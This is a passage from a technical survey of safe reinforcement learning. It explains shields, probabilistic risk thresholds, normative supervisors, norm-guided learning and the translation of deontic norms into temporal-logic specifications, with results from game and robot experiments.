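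The same merger fails for F delivered. "Wait one hour, then deliver" satisfies it, as does "wait two hours, then deliver", and so on. Some set of instructions always permits another hour of waiting, so an agent allowed to follow any of them could wait for ever. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial remedy. A shield can keep delivery possible by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. Under further assumptions, for example that the agent continues to try random actions now and then, the drone will eventually arrive.

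The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows and the labels are correct. If the environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won by the agent, and the shield no longer guarantees safety. Alshiekh and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a shield can be designed only for the environments its model describes. If the robot's camera system labels a lawn as pavement, the shield cannot keep the robot off it.

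The claim that the agent need not know about the rule also needs qualification. A post-posed shield works even on an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But the proof that learning still settles on a best policy generally depends on the agent being able to observe the shield's internal state. In the tank, for instance, whether the agent may close the valve depends on how long ago it opened it. Without that information, the same action would sometimes work and sometimes fail in what seems to the agent to be the same situation. For rules that only exclude certain situations, such as "never be in a garden uninvited", the agent often does not need to observe the shield's state.

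Worst-case reasoning can make a harmless-looking formula very strict. Suppose the model allows a householder to withdraw an invitation at any moment. The environment can then make G(garden → invited) false as soon as the robot has entered, so the shield will keep the robot out of every garden, including those it has been invited into. A designer who notices the problem can repair it by requiring an invitation only at the moment of entry and giving the robot ten seconds to leave once the householder withdraws it. Both requirements are safety specifications, so the repaired rule still only describes forbidden behaviour.

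### The early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small problems. In a nine-by-nine grid, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shield for this grid took two seconds to compute, and the shield for a larger grid with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots had negative rewards. In the larger grid, only one robot found the best path. It ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

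With a shield, a simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to the score, but it ensured that the submarine always surfaced before its oxygen ran out. Both shielded and unshielded agents learned to run the water tank efficiently, but the shielded ones learned much sooner.

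These tests show that a rule can hold throughout training with little or no loss of performance, and sometimes with a gain. They are weaker evidence about difficult environments, because the researchers could write down a good model of each environment they tested, and for the two grids the model was exact. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more, and researchers have only recently begun to use shields in robotics and autonomous driving.

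### Allowing a small risk

A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, so a shield that insisted on certainty might never let it take off. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced certainty with probability. They define the risk of an action as the lowest probability of a breach the agent can still achieve after taking it, assuming it acts as safely as possible from then on. If the safest action has risk r, the shield allows another action with risk q only if

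δ · q ≤ r,

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. If some action carries no risk at all, any δ above 0 blocks every action that does. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a move.

In the arcade game *Pac-Man*, the shield looked ten steps ahead to keep the player away from the ghosts. Its model left out the dots the player collects, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The table gives results over 300 training games for each maze.

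| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, unshielded | Average score, shielded | Games won, unshielded | Games won, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped least where several ghosts could surround the player, because ten steps of warning were too few for the player to escape. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 per cent.

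Tolerating some risk can also help an agent learn. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk over the next 20 steps than with no shield. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a longer route and lowered its final reward.

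However, small risks add up. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and two actions. Action A is safe, action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. If no disaster follows, it allows B at the second step for the same reason, and so on at each later step. An agent that takes B every time therefore has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

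Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent left or right, and on each side one action is safe and the other is fatal. The rule tolerates a 50 per cent risk of death. An agent that would take the fatal action on only one side obeys the rule, but an agent that would take it on both sides is certain to die. When an agent arrives on the left and tries to take the fatal action, the shield has no evidence of what it would have done on the right. The shield must either allow the action and give up its guarantee, or block it and interfere with some agents that obey the rule.

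For an absolute rule, the forbidden traces alone determine which actions to block. The view is weaker for a rule that tolerates some risk, because combining instructions that are each safe can exceed the limit, so somebody has to decide where the agent may take the permitted risk. Heck and colleagues construct shields that guarantee the total risk stays within the limit. In their tests, the most cautious of these shields allowed the same actions as absolute shields. Another becomes more permissive as it processes more records of behaviour, but it may need a great many of them.

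In practice, designers often accept a threshold at each step. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates ready-made tools with thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent for an agent crossing slippery ground beside lava. The threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model instead of a given one. This matters especially for language-model agents, which rarely come with a model of everything their tools can do.

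### Shields that work during operation

Computing a shield for every possible situation in advance can take a long time. Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours for their largest *Pac-Man* maze. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues instead compute the risks while the agent is running. They tested this on a two-player version of *Snake* in which a snake can turn only at crossings. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn at the next crossing. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. The method therefore suits agents that have time between decisions or can safely wait for a late answer.

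Rules can also change during operation. A shield computed for one specification can't be reused for another, and recomputing it may take too long. Corsi and colleagues studied a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, with each new obstacle adding a prohibition. Any of the 400 cells in its field of view might be blocked, so there were 2⁴⁰⁰ possible specifications. The researchers computed one small shield per cell in advance, which took between three and nineteen minutes in total, depending on how finely they divided the space.

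When the robot detects obstacles, the method combines the matching shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave no action at all, for example if one shield allows only a left turn at some point and another allows only a right turn. The method therefore removes such dead ends, then any action that could lead into them, and continues until every remaining position has a safe action. In 70 random navigation problems for each level of detail, this took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield.

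The same idea would suit the delivery robot. A designer could prepare one shield for each garden on the route and combine the shields for gardens the robot has no invitation to enter. An invitation to number 12 would remove that garden's shield from the combination. The robot could then receive an invitation during the working day without anyone rewriting a formula, as long as the designer had prepared a shield for that garden.

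Withdrawing the invitation is harder, because the robot may already be in the garden. Corsi and colleagues face a similar problem when a new obstacle comes into view. Their robot treats everything beyond its field of view as blocked, and keeps using its old shield until it reaches a position where the new one can take over. They prove that this is safe if obstacles never move. The proof does not cover a garden that becomes forbidden while the robot is in it, which is like an obstacle appearing underneath the robot. The robot also sometimes got stuck because of this caution.

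### An agent that has not learned the rule

One objection is that a shielded agent does not learn to follow the rule itself. The shield blocks forbidden actions before the agent can experience their consequences, so the agent may keep choosing them indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this. In one version of their method, when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent credits the resulting reward to the unsafe action. Its best policy can then include unsafe actions, because the shield will always replace them.

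Könighofer and colleagues tested how much this matters in their *Snake* experiments. They trained agents to win by cutting off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. Some agents trained without a shield, some with one, and others with an "informed" shield, which also deducted 100 points for every action it blocked. A strict shield blocked any action with a risk above 1 per cent, and a lenient one blocked only those above 50 per cent. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

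| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agents trained with one did clearly worse than the agent trained without one. Penalties for blocked actions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from than an actual crash of the snake, because they fall on an action that might lead to a collision several steps later.

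Defenders of shielding can argue that the right-hand column is the one that matters, because the shield is part of the system and stays on. In that column the four agents are almost level, and none of them lost a game through a collision. The 2025 overview by Könighofer and colleagues presents relying on the shield as an advantage. An agent need not learn what the shield already enforces, so its reward can be simpler. The unshielded agent also became careful by crashing repeatedly during training, which is harmless in a computer game but would be unacceptable for a car. It learned that collisions lose points, which is hardly the same as respecting a rule, and it still won more games when it had a shield.

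Some evidence suggests that the shield should be present from the start of training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield learned near-optimal behaviour within its limits, whereas a shield added after training could conflict with the strategy the agent had already learned. In *Snake* that conflict seems to have been mild, since the agent given a shield only after training still won 913 games.

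The answer holds only while the shield is running. When the shield was removed, the agent trained with the plain strict shield had 208 fewer wins in 1,000, while the agent trained without one had 43 fewer. An engineer who copies a shield-trained policy to a machine without the shield, or switches the shield off to save computing time, may end up with a more dangerous agent than ordinary training would have produced. The shield and its model therefore need protection against failure and tampering, like any other safety-critical part.

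## The case that agents must reason with norms that can be broken

A shield keeps an agent safe as long as the agent starts in the winning region and the environment behaves as the model allows. Once a breach has happened or become unavoidable, a specification that only separates good traces from bad ones gives no further guidance. Researchers who come to learning agents from deontic logic think breaches will be common, since they expect an agent that works among people to break a rule now and then. A norm describes what is ideal, so it stays in force after a breach, and these researchers want it to keep guiding the agent.

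Norms also depend on one another. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, argues that the difficulty begins with a whole *normative system*, while a single rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour in town, may be simple to enforce. In a normative system, obligations, prohibitions and permissions interact with *constitutive norms*, which state that one thing counts as another. For example, a hospital might forbid violations of patients' privacy and have another rule that opening a certain file counts as such a violation. An agent that opens the file then breaks the privacy rule, even though that rule doesn't mention files.

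Norms can also conflict. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the example of Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*. A robot must obey orders, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with an order. Its owners send it to fetch selenium from a dangerous deposit on Mercury. The order is inadequate, which weakens the duty to obey, and the robot was expensive, which strengthens the duty to protect itself. The two duties balance, so the fixed ranking of the norms does not settle what the robot should do, and it circles the deposit endlessly.

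An agent that only avoids the traces on a list cannot work out which duties apply to it now, because the list contains only the results of that reasoning. Whether this is a defect depends on how often the agent meets situations that whoever wrote the list did not think through.

### Rules made impossible to break and rules with sanctions

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots share an environment, have long distinguished two ways to implement a norm. *Regimentation* makes the bad behaviour impossible, while *enforcement* leaves it possible but attaches a sanction, such as a fine.

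Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, give the example of an online marketplace whose designer wants traders to pay on time. In their formalism, a norm has a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. For instance, a buyer who has received the goods must pay by the end of the month or lose a deposit. The marketplace could instead regiment the norm by holding back the goods until the buyer has paid.

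Regimentation removes every possible course of events in which the norm is broken. Enforcement keeps them and marks the moment of the breach with the sanction. The designer can then ask whether a trader can reach some goal without any sanction, or how many fines a trader determined to cheat would have to pay.

Alechina and colleagues give several reasons for keeping norms separate from the physical limits on what agents can do. Norms change more often than physical limits, and separating the two lets a designer maintain each independently or try different norms in the same environment. Agents can also break enforced norms, and the sanction may depend on the circumstances.

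In this scheme, a shield regiments norms, meaning that it prevents the agent from breaking them. That works only if some course of events complies with every regimented norm, which Alechina and colleagues have to assume. Enforcement doesn't require this assumption, because an agent facing two conflicting norms can break one and incur the sanction.

They define a violation in a branching-time temporal logic with operators for the past. An agent violates an obligation if the condition came true before the deadline and the agent has still not done what it had to do when the deadline arrives. As Anderson's violation label already suggested, the dispute over breakable norms is therefore not simply between deontic and temporal logic.

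### How the normative supervisor works

Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori, the critic of LTL, introduced the *normative supervisor* in 2021 and developed it further in 2022. It is a separate module that stands between a trained agent and its actions. In each new situation, it goes through five steps:

1. **Translate the situation.** A labelling function turns the agent's observations into facts, such as "the light is red". The supervisor needs no model of how the environment behaves.
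2. **Translate the norms.** "p is obligatory when q" becomes q ⇒ O(p), a rule that holds by default. A prohibition is an obligation to do the opposite. A strong permission becomes a *defeater*, q ⇝ O(p), which can block the conclusion O(¬p) but cannot establish O(p). The designer can rank conflicting rules. Further rules state that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. **Derive what applies.** A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which obligations and prohibitions follow. The time it needs grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.
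4. **Filter the actions.** The supervisor removes every action that the prover has shown to be forbidden, and the agent takes the action it values most among the rest.
5. **Pick the lesser evil.** If no action remains, the supervisor counts how many applicable rules each action conflicts with and offers those with the lowest count.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes a traffic rule that shows the derivation at work. A car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if that is safe. Driving straight on and turning right both count as proceeding. In the supervisor's original format, the rules could look like this:

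- **R1**: red ⇒ O(¬proceed)
- **R2**: O(¬proceed) ⇒ O(¬straight)
- **R3**: O(¬proceed) ⇒ O(¬right)
- **R4**: red, safe ⇝ O(right)

Suppose the light is red and a right turn is safe. The prover reasons as follows:

1. "Red" is a fact and no rule opposes R1, so proceeding is forbidden.
2. This triggers R2. No rule opposes it either, so driving straight on is forbidden.
3. It also triggers R3. But both conditions of R4 are true and no rule outranks R4, so the prover cannot conclude that turning right is forbidden.

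The supervisor removes "straight" and leaves "right" and "wait". Turning right does not become obligatory, because R4 is a defeater and only blocks the ban on turning right. If a cyclist then pulls up less than a metre away, which counts as unsafe, R4 no longer applies, so turning right is banned and the car has to wait.

The LTL formula G(red → (wait ∨ (right ∧ safe))) allows exactly the same actions as the derivation in both situations, so the derivation does not classify the car's behaviour any better. Its advantage is that it keeps the rules separate. If a council forbids right turns on red at one junction, the designer adds a rule that outranks R4, and the prover derives the consequences for every other norm that mentions turning or proceeding.

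The supervisor and the formula differ more when no action is safe. An absolute shield then has nothing to allow. A probabilistic shield always allows the least risky action, but if every action is certain to break some rule, all are equally risky and the shield allows them all. The supervisor can still select an action that conflicts with one norm over an action that conflicts with three.

### Learning from the prover's verdicts

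In the early experiments, the supervisor monitored an agent playing *Pac-Man* under a norm against eating ghosts, which normally earns extra points. According to Neufeld, the few remaining violations all occurred when the agent had no compliant action available.

The supervisor cannot prevent such situations, because the agent planned without considering the norms. Neufeld compares this to a car that reaches a private road on its planned route. The supervisor forbids it to continue, so it has to turn back, although it could have chosen a different route from the start. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally.

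*Norm-guided reinforcement learning*, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, uses the same prover during training. After each action, the prover checks whether the action was forbidden. The agent receives a separate norm score of −1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. For every action, the agent learns to estimate both future reward and future norm score. In the ranked version, it considers only the actions with the best estimated norm score and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

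Using two separate scores avoids having to find a penalty large enough to keep the delivery robot out of the garden, because the garden route has a worse norm score however much time it saves. Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies count as compliant, because changing it from 1 to 10 multiplies every norm score by 10 and leaves their order the same.

The 2022 experiments used a small version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost on a five-by-three grid. Pac-Man's main duty was to be benevolent. This duty covered ghosts only indirectly, because eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person, which counted as not being benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

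| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts but ruined its play. Norm-guided training alone preserved the score, but the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With both, the agent won the most games, had the highest score and ate only one ghost. It ate that ghost by accident, running into it just as it became edible.

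Neufeld then added one norm, an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, and trained the norm-guided agents again. The permission overrode the derived ban without any change to the duty of benevolence, and the agents ate exactly as many ghosts as the unconstrained agent. A designer using a compliance formula would have had to find the ban and remove it.

Experiments in a larger maze with two ghosts showed that correct reasoning about norms does not guarantee that an agent can learn from it. The agents estimated values from a few features of the situation, including the number of nearby ghosts of either colour. When the norms permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one, the norm-guided agent avoided both, because its features did not capture the distinction the prover had made. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per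 game. The ranked version of the method also failed in this maze, because Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not break a norm.

### Counting violations

Norm-guided learning was meant to handle breakable norms, but it had a serious gap. It punished an action equally whether the action broke one norm or several, so the agent had no reason to fulfil a contrary-to-duty obligation.

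Neufeld demonstrated this in 2024 with a game in which a merchant carries goods across a map. The merchant must not enter dangerous areas, but it has to pass through one to cross the map. If bandits attack it there, it must negotiate, and unloading its goods counts as negotiating. Fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks only one, but each lowers the norm score by one point, so the trained agent fought and kept its goods. The supervisor handled this case correctly because it counts conflicts.

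The repair starts by broadening the definition of a violation. Originally, an action was a violation only if the prover could show that the action itself was forbidden. Now a violation occurs whenever the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case. This also allows for duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. If singing counted as negotiating, as unloading does, the old format would have made each of them both obligatory and forbidden, whereas under the new definition either one fulfils the duty.

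The agent then keeps the actions with the best long-term norm score, narrows them down to those with the fewest immediate violations, and takes the most rewarding of these. The retrained merchant unloaded its goods. On another map, it deliberately entered a dangerous area because the route that avoided it led through two others.

The repair is only partial, because the long-term norm score still counts the steps at which the agent breaks any norm, and the number of violations matters only when scores are tied. Ignoring the discount for later steps, an agent would therefore prefer one step that breaks three norms to two steps that each break one. Neufeld considers graded punishments but points out that they bring back the problem of choosing how large each punishment should be. A later method, normative restraining bolts, gives each norm its own penalty.

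### Two recent variants

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) starts from a different account of duty, on which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds under its best available behaviour. What each duty requires is written as a formula in a probabilistic temporal logic. For example, a robot ought to ensure a probability of at least 0.85 that it avoids a hazard until it reaches its goal.

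Their algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, including the probabilities. It starts with a policy that fulfils the duty and goes through the situations one by one. In each, it considers only actions that keep the probability of success at or above the threshold, and it switches to a different action if that increases the expected reward. It stops when no single change helps. The result may be far from the best policy. In a model with six situations, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26 when the best was worth 79. Occasional random choices helped it move on from such policies to better ones. On a harder duty in the same model, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

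The check on each action also seems flawed, because it compares the threshold with the probability of success from the current situation, not from the start. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an agent reaches a junction with probability 0.6, failing otherwise. If its action at the junction succeeds with probability 0.9, its overall chance of success is 0.54, which is enough. An action with a higher reward but a 0.5 chance of success would also pass the check, but it would lower the overall chance to 0.3. The proof that the final policy always fulfils the duty appears not to account for such cases.

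This method supports the case for breakable norms less than the paper's title suggests. Makarova and Abbas note that their main theorem does not use the deontic part of the logic, and the algorithm works directly on the temporal formula. In practice, their agent treats a duty much as a probabilistic shield enforces a safety rule. They leave conflicts between norms to future work.

The "Pinocchio" pipeline, which Alcaraz presented in 2026, focuses on disputed exceptions to norms. Each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, has a software model that generates arguments for or against applying a norm. Suppose an autonomous taxi has stopped on the road, which is normally forbidden. The company's model generates the argument that taxis may stop there for passengers. The police model generates the counterargument that a nearby car park has free spaces. Nothing rebuts the counterargument,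 so the exception fails and the taxi has violated the ban.

The pipeline evaluates the situation an action has led to. The agent learns separate estimates of reward and violations, as in norm-guided learning. Alcaraz tested the pipeline on a ten-by-ten grid, where a taxi had to collect a passenger without speeding, driving on the pavement or stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 of a possible 79 points while avoiding violations. In another test, a simulated human operator sometimes cancelled the exceptions to the speed limit, and the taxi adapted. In a version that was more tolerant of violations, the taxi committed one to take a short cut across the pavement that increased its reward.

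In one version of the grid, the taxi was allowed to speed if it was running late with a passenger, and it could run late only in the evening. When Alcaraz removed the penalty for delay before the pick-up, the taxi waited until evening so that it could speed without breaking a norm. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. A shield for the formula G(speeding → late) would allow the same behavior, because the loophole is in the exception, not in the logic used to express it.

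After training, the designer can remove the parties' models, which keeps their arguments private. The taxi then acts on its learned estimates and no longer reasons about norms. A norm-guided agent without a supervisor does the same. Of the methods described here, only the supervisor derives obligations while the agent acts.

### What the reasoning costs

Running a theorem prover at every step takes time. In the merchant game, 3,000 rounds of training took about 4.5 seconds with the prover. Neufeld reduced this to 0.02 seconds by using an idea from shielding. Before training, the prover counts the violations for every combination of labels and actions and stores the results in a table. Building the table took about half a second, but its size doubles with each extra label the norms mention, so 30 labels would produce more than a billion combinations. Shields have a similar problem, since the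 computation they need grows with the number of situations in the model.

The table narrows the gap between the two views. Once it exists, the supervisor can look up labels and actions in it, as a shield might, and needs no deontic logic while the agent is running. The remaining difference is that the table contains the number of violations, whereas a safety formula yields only "allowed" or "forbidden".

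The supervisor is short-sighted in a way that shields are not. A shield with a suitable model would have stopped the car before it entered the one-way street, because its backward search marks positions from which a violation is unavoidable. But the supervisor doesn't need a model, so it can be used where nobody can supply one. Norm-guided learning gains foresight from experience, but the agent has to break norms during training to learn which actions lead to violations.

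The supervisor also cannot handle duties that extend over time, as Neufeld acknowledges. Its logic describes one situation at a time. A rule such as "leave within ten seconds" is easy to state in LTL, but a designer using the supervisor would need an extra label to keep track of the seconds.

Both approaches depend on correct labels and on rules that people write by hand. The supervisor's designer must also decide what counts as what and how to rank conflicting norms. A fixed ranking may not be enough, as in Asimov's story. Neufeld notes that it cannot resolve dilemmas in which two norms do not directly contradict each other but the agent cannot fulfil both. The Pinocchio pipeline includes an algorithm that learns exceptions from records of behaviour, but somebody still has to supply the norms.

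## Turning permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations into prohibitions

If a theorem prover can work out before training which situations break a norm, a designer can give those situations to a shield as a list of prohibitions. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues tried this with whole sets of norms. They wrote two algorithms that generate a compliance specification in LTL from norms in defeasible deontic logic, the language of the normative supervisor.

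### From norms to forbidden situations

The first algorithm handles norms about situations. Neufeld illustrates it with two norms for a building. When a room is empty, save electricity, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The labels are "on", for the lights, and "empty". The algorithm has four steps:

1. List every combination of labels that could be true together. Two labels give four combinations.
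2. Give each combination to the prover as a set of facts, along with the norms.
3. Mark the combination as bad if the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case.
4. Forbid every bad combination at every moment.

| Lights | Room | Derived obligation | Fulfilled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Occupied | None | – | Fine |
| Off | Empty | Save electricity | Yes | Fine |
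| On | Occupied | None | – | Fine |
| On | Empty | Save electricity | No | Bad |

The result is G¬(on ∧ empty). Neufeld and colleagues prove that the generated formula is true of exactly the traces that break no norm, provided the norms mention only labels and concepts defined from labels.

The printed formula needs a small correction for this to hold, because it lists the labels that are true in a bad combination but omits those that are false. For the delivery robot, the bad combination is "in a garden and not invited". The printed formula would turn this into G¬garden, which also bans visits by invitation. Including the false label gives G¬(garden ∧ ¬invited), which is equivalent to the familiar G(garden → invited).

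With that correction, a strong permission causes no trouble. The prover includes the invitation when it evaluates each combination, and the permission becomes part of the condition under which the ban applies. The same method works for ranked norms. Suppose the robot must stop when an ambulance approaches and must not stop when it is running late, and the duty to stop takes priority. The ban on stopping then becomes "do not stop when you are running late and no ambulance is near". A designer could do this by hand for two norms, but Neufeld doubts that anyone could do it reliably for all the traffic laws of a region.

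As with the supervisor's precomputed table, the amount of computation depends on the number of label combinations, each of which requires a run of the prover. Ten labels give only 1,024 combinations, but the game Neufeld and colleagues used as a test has 29 labels, which give about 537 million. Neufeld points out that the algorithm can skip labels the norms don't use, which helps a great deal when the norms are few. One set of norms for that game uses only three labels, so it needs only eight combinations.

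The algorithm runs once, before training, and has to run again whenever the norms change. The prover does all the reasoning about which norms override others before the formula exists, so the shield enforces the conclusions of that reasoning but contains no deontic logic itself.

### Norms about actions

Many norms concern what an agent does, but the labels describe the situation it is in. For example, a driver at a red light must stop. No label records whether the driver stops, so the first algorithm marks every red light as a bad situation. It also misses a ban on drinking while driving, because no label records drinking.

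The second algorithm therefore runs the prover again on each combination of labels paired with each action. If an action turns a bad combination into a compliant one, the algorithm removes the combination from the bad list and makes the action mandatory there. If an action causes a violation in an otherwise acceptable combination, the algorithm forbids the action there.

Since these formulas cannot mention actions, the designer has to describe each action by a condition that holds before it and a condition that holds after it. Neufeld describes stopping as "driving now and not driving next", which yields

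G(red → (driving ∧ X ¬driving)).

This formula fails if the light stays red for two steps. At the first step, it requires the car to have stopped by the second, but at the second step, it requires the car to be driving. No trace can meet both requirements, so a car that waits at the light counts as breaking the rule.

In another of Neufeld's examples, you must sound your horn if an oncoming driver swerves into your lane. If the designer describes sounding the horn as "the other driver is swerving now and not swerving next", the description leaves out the case in which you sound the horn and the other driver ignores it. It also counts you as compliant if you do nothing and the other driver happens to recover. A description is reliable only if it fits every outcome of the action and fits no other action.

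### The environmentally friendly merchant

In the test game, which Neufeld later reused for norm-guided learning, a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. On the way, the merchant can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks, then pick them up. It earns a reward for each extraction and pickup, and another for delivering the goods. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape never works in the version used here.

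One set of norms requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as unfriendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation. As an exception, the merchant may pick up wood if it isn't carrying any. The algorithms reduced all this to a single prohibition, which simplifies to

G((wood ∧ carrying) → X ¬collected).

Here "wood" means there is wood in the merchant's cell, "carrying" means the merchant already has some, and "collected" means it has just picked up the wood in the cell. The best path under this formula is the same one the normative supervisor produces, and the merchant arrives with exactly one piece of wood. It still fells the other trees on its path, because felling earns a small reward even if the merchant leaves the wood behind.

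A stricter set of norms closes that gap by counting felling a tree as deforestation too, but whenever the merchant may pick up wood, it may also fell a tree. Governatori's translation of the Privacy Act failed on a permission that follows from another permission. That caused no difficulty here, because the prover derived the permission to fell before the algorithms wrote any formula. The algorithms added the prohibition G((tree ∧ carrying) → X ¬wood), and on the best path the merchant fells only one tree. The supervisor again gives the same path.

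However, the added prohibition covers more than felling. It defines felling as being in a cell with a tree and then in a cell with wood, and the merchant can also make that change just by walking. If a merchant carrying wood steps from a cell with a tree into an adjacent cell that already has wood, it violates the formula, and a shield would block the step even though it harms nothing.

This problem comes from the choice of labels, though Neufeld and colleagues present it as a limit of translating norms into LTL. LTL can use a label for an action as easily as one for a place. With a label "felling", true whenever the merchant is cutting down a tree, the rule becomes G(felling → ¬carrying), and walking no longer affects compliance. The shield for the hot-water tank already enforced a rule about an action, opening the valve. Neufeld avoids such labels for the practical reason that the learning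 method that uses the formulas would have to support them.

Deontic logic still requires a precise description of conduct. In the cube-pushing experiment of Waldner and colleagues, a deontic reasoner derived that the centre cell was forbidden, but someone had to define when a cube is in a cell. They judged the same 400 recorded runs of their law-abiding agent by several readings of the rule. The agent complied in 65.5 per cent of runs if no part of the cube may ever cross the cell, 94.8 per cent if only the centre of the cube counts, and 97.8 per cent if the centre counts only while the cube is at rest.

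### Gentle murder

An exception suspends a duty, so a formula can leave the duty out wherever the exception applies. A contrary-to-duty obligation is harder to translate because the original duty stays in force.

Deontic logicians often illustrate contrary-to-duty obligations with Forrester's 1984 example, the "gentle murder". Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, state it in three sentences: Smith should not murder Jones; if Smith murders Jones, he should do so gently; Smith murders Jones. Standard deontic logic cannot accommodate all three, because murdering gently entails murdering. A duty to murder gently therefore implies a duty to murder, which contradicts the first sentence. Claßen and Delgrande also give a harmless version in which a household robot should leave a precious vase alone, but should be gentle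 if moving the vase becomes necessary.

To generate a formula for such norms, a designer must decide what compliance means. Neufeld and colleagues call a trace *fully compliant* if it breaks no obligation, and *weakly compliant* if, for every obligation it breaks, it fulfils another that the breach has triggered. They prove that each definition makes one of the two norms redundant.

Their Proposition 1 concerns full compliance. If the robot obeys the ban on moving the vase, the duty to be gentle never comes into force, so the robot cannot violate it. In LTL, G¬moved implies G(moved → gentle), so deleting the second formula does not change which traces fully comply.

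Under weak compliance, the ban is redundant (Proposition 2). Deleting it cannot turn a weakly compliant trace into a violating one, because that leaves one fewer obligation to break. Restoring it to a trace that is weakly compliant without it cannot create a violation either. If the robot never moves the vase, it obeys the ban. If it does move the vase, it must have been gentle for the trace to be weakly compliant without the ban. It has therefore fulfilled the secondary duty that matches its breach of the ban, and the trace is still weakly compliant. The only remaining requirement is G(moved → gentle). The proof assumes that no other norm depends on the ban and that no third duty takes over if the robot is rough.

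| What the robot does | Full compliance: G¬moved | Weak compliance: G(moved → gentle) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase alone | True | True |
| Moves it once, gently | False | True |
| Moves it five times, gently | False | True |
| Moves it once, roughly | False | False |

Under the strict formula, the robot has no reason to be gentle once it has touched the vase, while the lenient formula gives it no reason to avoid touching it.

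Weak compliance is the right standard when fulfilling the secondary duty compensates for the breach, as destroying the data does in the Privacy Act. Murder requires a different standard because, as Neufeld and colleagues put it, the duty to kill gently "should not give us license to murder".

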